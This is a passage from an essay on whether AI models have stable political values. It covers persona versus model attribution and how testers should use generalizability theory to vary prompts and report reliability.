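The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman made a related argument about opinion polls in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They proposed that most people have no finished opinion on most issues, only a mixture of considerations that point in different directions, and that people answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might have six reasons to favour a tax on the rich and four to oppose it. If the question follows several others about struggling businesses, more of the four will come to mind, and the answer may change although the person has learned nothing new.

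In Zaller and Feldman's theory, the ten considerations persist from one interview to the next, and a person with nine reasons for the tax and one against will support it under almost any wording. Repeated questions in varied settings would show which way the considerations lean and how evenly they divide, which a single question can't show. The equivalent for a model is the average of its answers across contexts, together with the spread around that average.

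The parallel with people has limits. A person who has defended a tax may remember doing so and feel some pressure to be consistent, while a model without memory can defend the tax in one conversation and attack it in another at the same time. Models' answers also change more. A paragraph of instructions moved all seven models across the midpoint from liberty to authority, and few people would change their questionnaire answers that much because a researcher asked them to, except as a game. So the human evidence undermines the inference that a model has no values because its answers change, but it can't show that models' values are as firm as people's.

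### Model, persona or conversation

The size of those changes matters less if the answers belong to different characters. Whether they do depends on what has the values, and philosophers have proposed several candidates.

The most obvious thing that could have default values is the model itself, meaning the trained weights and the program that runs them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejects this, partly because a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) similarly argues that the characters that appear in conversations are real, not illusions. Jonathan Birch considers them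 illusions because, in his view, too little connects one step of the computation with the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that a model stores internal activations for every earlier token and draws on them as it writes. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and altered the stored activations for the model's earlier turns without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the altered ones. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that stored activations can carry a character through a conversation in a form the transcript doesn't show.

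They then argue that a persona, such as the helpful assistant, may be a better candidate than a whole conversation. They define a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model returns to in many contexts. They distinguish it from a role, which the assistant can play while keeping its own values. This distinction could explain why a model can call itself Voldemort and still refuse a harmful request.

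| What has the values | What "default values" would mean | What a tester should vary |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The pattern of answers over all contexts and characters | Personas, tasks and wording |
| The assistant persona | The values of the character that appears when the prompt doesn't assign one | Tasks, wording and questioners, while checking that the character stays the same |
| The conversation | The values with which most conversations begin | Many new conversations, and some long ones to see whether the values drift |

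On the second view, most of the evidence from extreme political prompts is irrelevant, since it concerns roles or other characters. The designated context also has a better justification than convention, because a tester reaches the assistant by leaving out any persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the assistant this way.

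Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a model has deeper preferences beneath its characters. They fitted utilities to two open models' choices between tasks, then trained a simple formula, using only the assistant persona, to predict those utilities from each model's activations. When they gave Gemma an evil persona, its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the formula's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. The formula was evidently tracking, at least partly, what the current character favoured, not only what the assistant would have. They found no clear sign of preferences that the model held whatever its persona.

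This is evidence against the idea that a tester could find the model's real values by removing the assistant persona. It is not conclusive, because the study used only a handful of prompted personas and a prediction of 0.24 is weak. Attributing the values to the assistant also doesn't fully answer the sceptic. A model is presumably still the assistant when it writes a school essay or explains its verdict before giving it, yet its answers change. The persona view explains the largest shifts, but many of the smaller ones would be changes within one character.

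### What testers should report

Whichever of these views is right, a score from one prompt supports only a claim about that prompt. Researchers should write "the model chose left-wing answers to these 62 statements, with lettered options and no persona" rather than "the model leans left". From the longer version, a reader who runs a writing tool can see that nobody has yet tested anything like it.

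To claim more, testers have to say which other contexts the claim covers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to do this with generalizability theory, a method for estimating how far a score would hold under other conditions that a researcher considers equally acceptable. The researcher has to decide which conditions are acceptable before doing any statistics. For example, a paraphrase that adds a new criterion is a different test, so its results don't belong in the same average.

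The method then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. Let σ²_M be the variance between models, σ²_MC the variance from models reacting differently to the same context, and σ²_ε the random variation between runs. If a tester uses n_c contexts with n_r runs in each, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_MC/n_c + σ²_ε/(n_c n_r)]

It is 1 if the ranking would be the same in any acceptable contexts, and close to 0 if the ranking depends entirely on the tester's choice of contexts. Suppose the three variances are 25, 60 and 15 (invented numbers), and the tester can run the questionnaire ten times on each model.

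| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One context, ten runs | 25 / (25 + 60 + 1.5) | 0.29 |
| Ten contexts, one run each | 25 / (25 + 6 + 1.5) | 0.77 |

Both designs take the same amount of computation. Repeating one prompt averages out random noise but not the larger effect of the prompt itself, so consistent answers to a repeated prompt are poor evidence of stable values. Bućan and colleagues found the same imbalance on the economic scale, where the interaction of prompt and model accounted for 8.4% of the variance and differences between runs for at most about 1%.

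The formula omits the variance that context adds to every model equally, because it can't change which of two models ranks further to the left. A tester who wants to measure how far left one model is must count that variance as error too, and will need many more contexts for the same precision.

Some differences between test setups should not be handled by averaging. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random sources of variance, such as the choice among equivalent wordings, from fixed choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Testing more wordings at one temperature reduces the random error but not the error from the fixed choices, so testers should either repeat the study with other settings or report beside the main result how much it depends on them.

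Tasks such as essays and news articles are closer to the second kind. A tester can average over ten paraphrases because nobody cares which one a user types. But readers may care whether a lean appears in essays or in news articles, so each task needs its own result. A score is also noisier when it rests on few questions, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* notes about the economic score in its political test, which uses only 18.

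Bućan and colleagues recommend publishing both a model's default position and how far instructions can move it. This range may be more useful than the default to a company that will write its own system prompt, while the default matters more to people who use an app as it comes. Both groups also need to know how often the model took no position.
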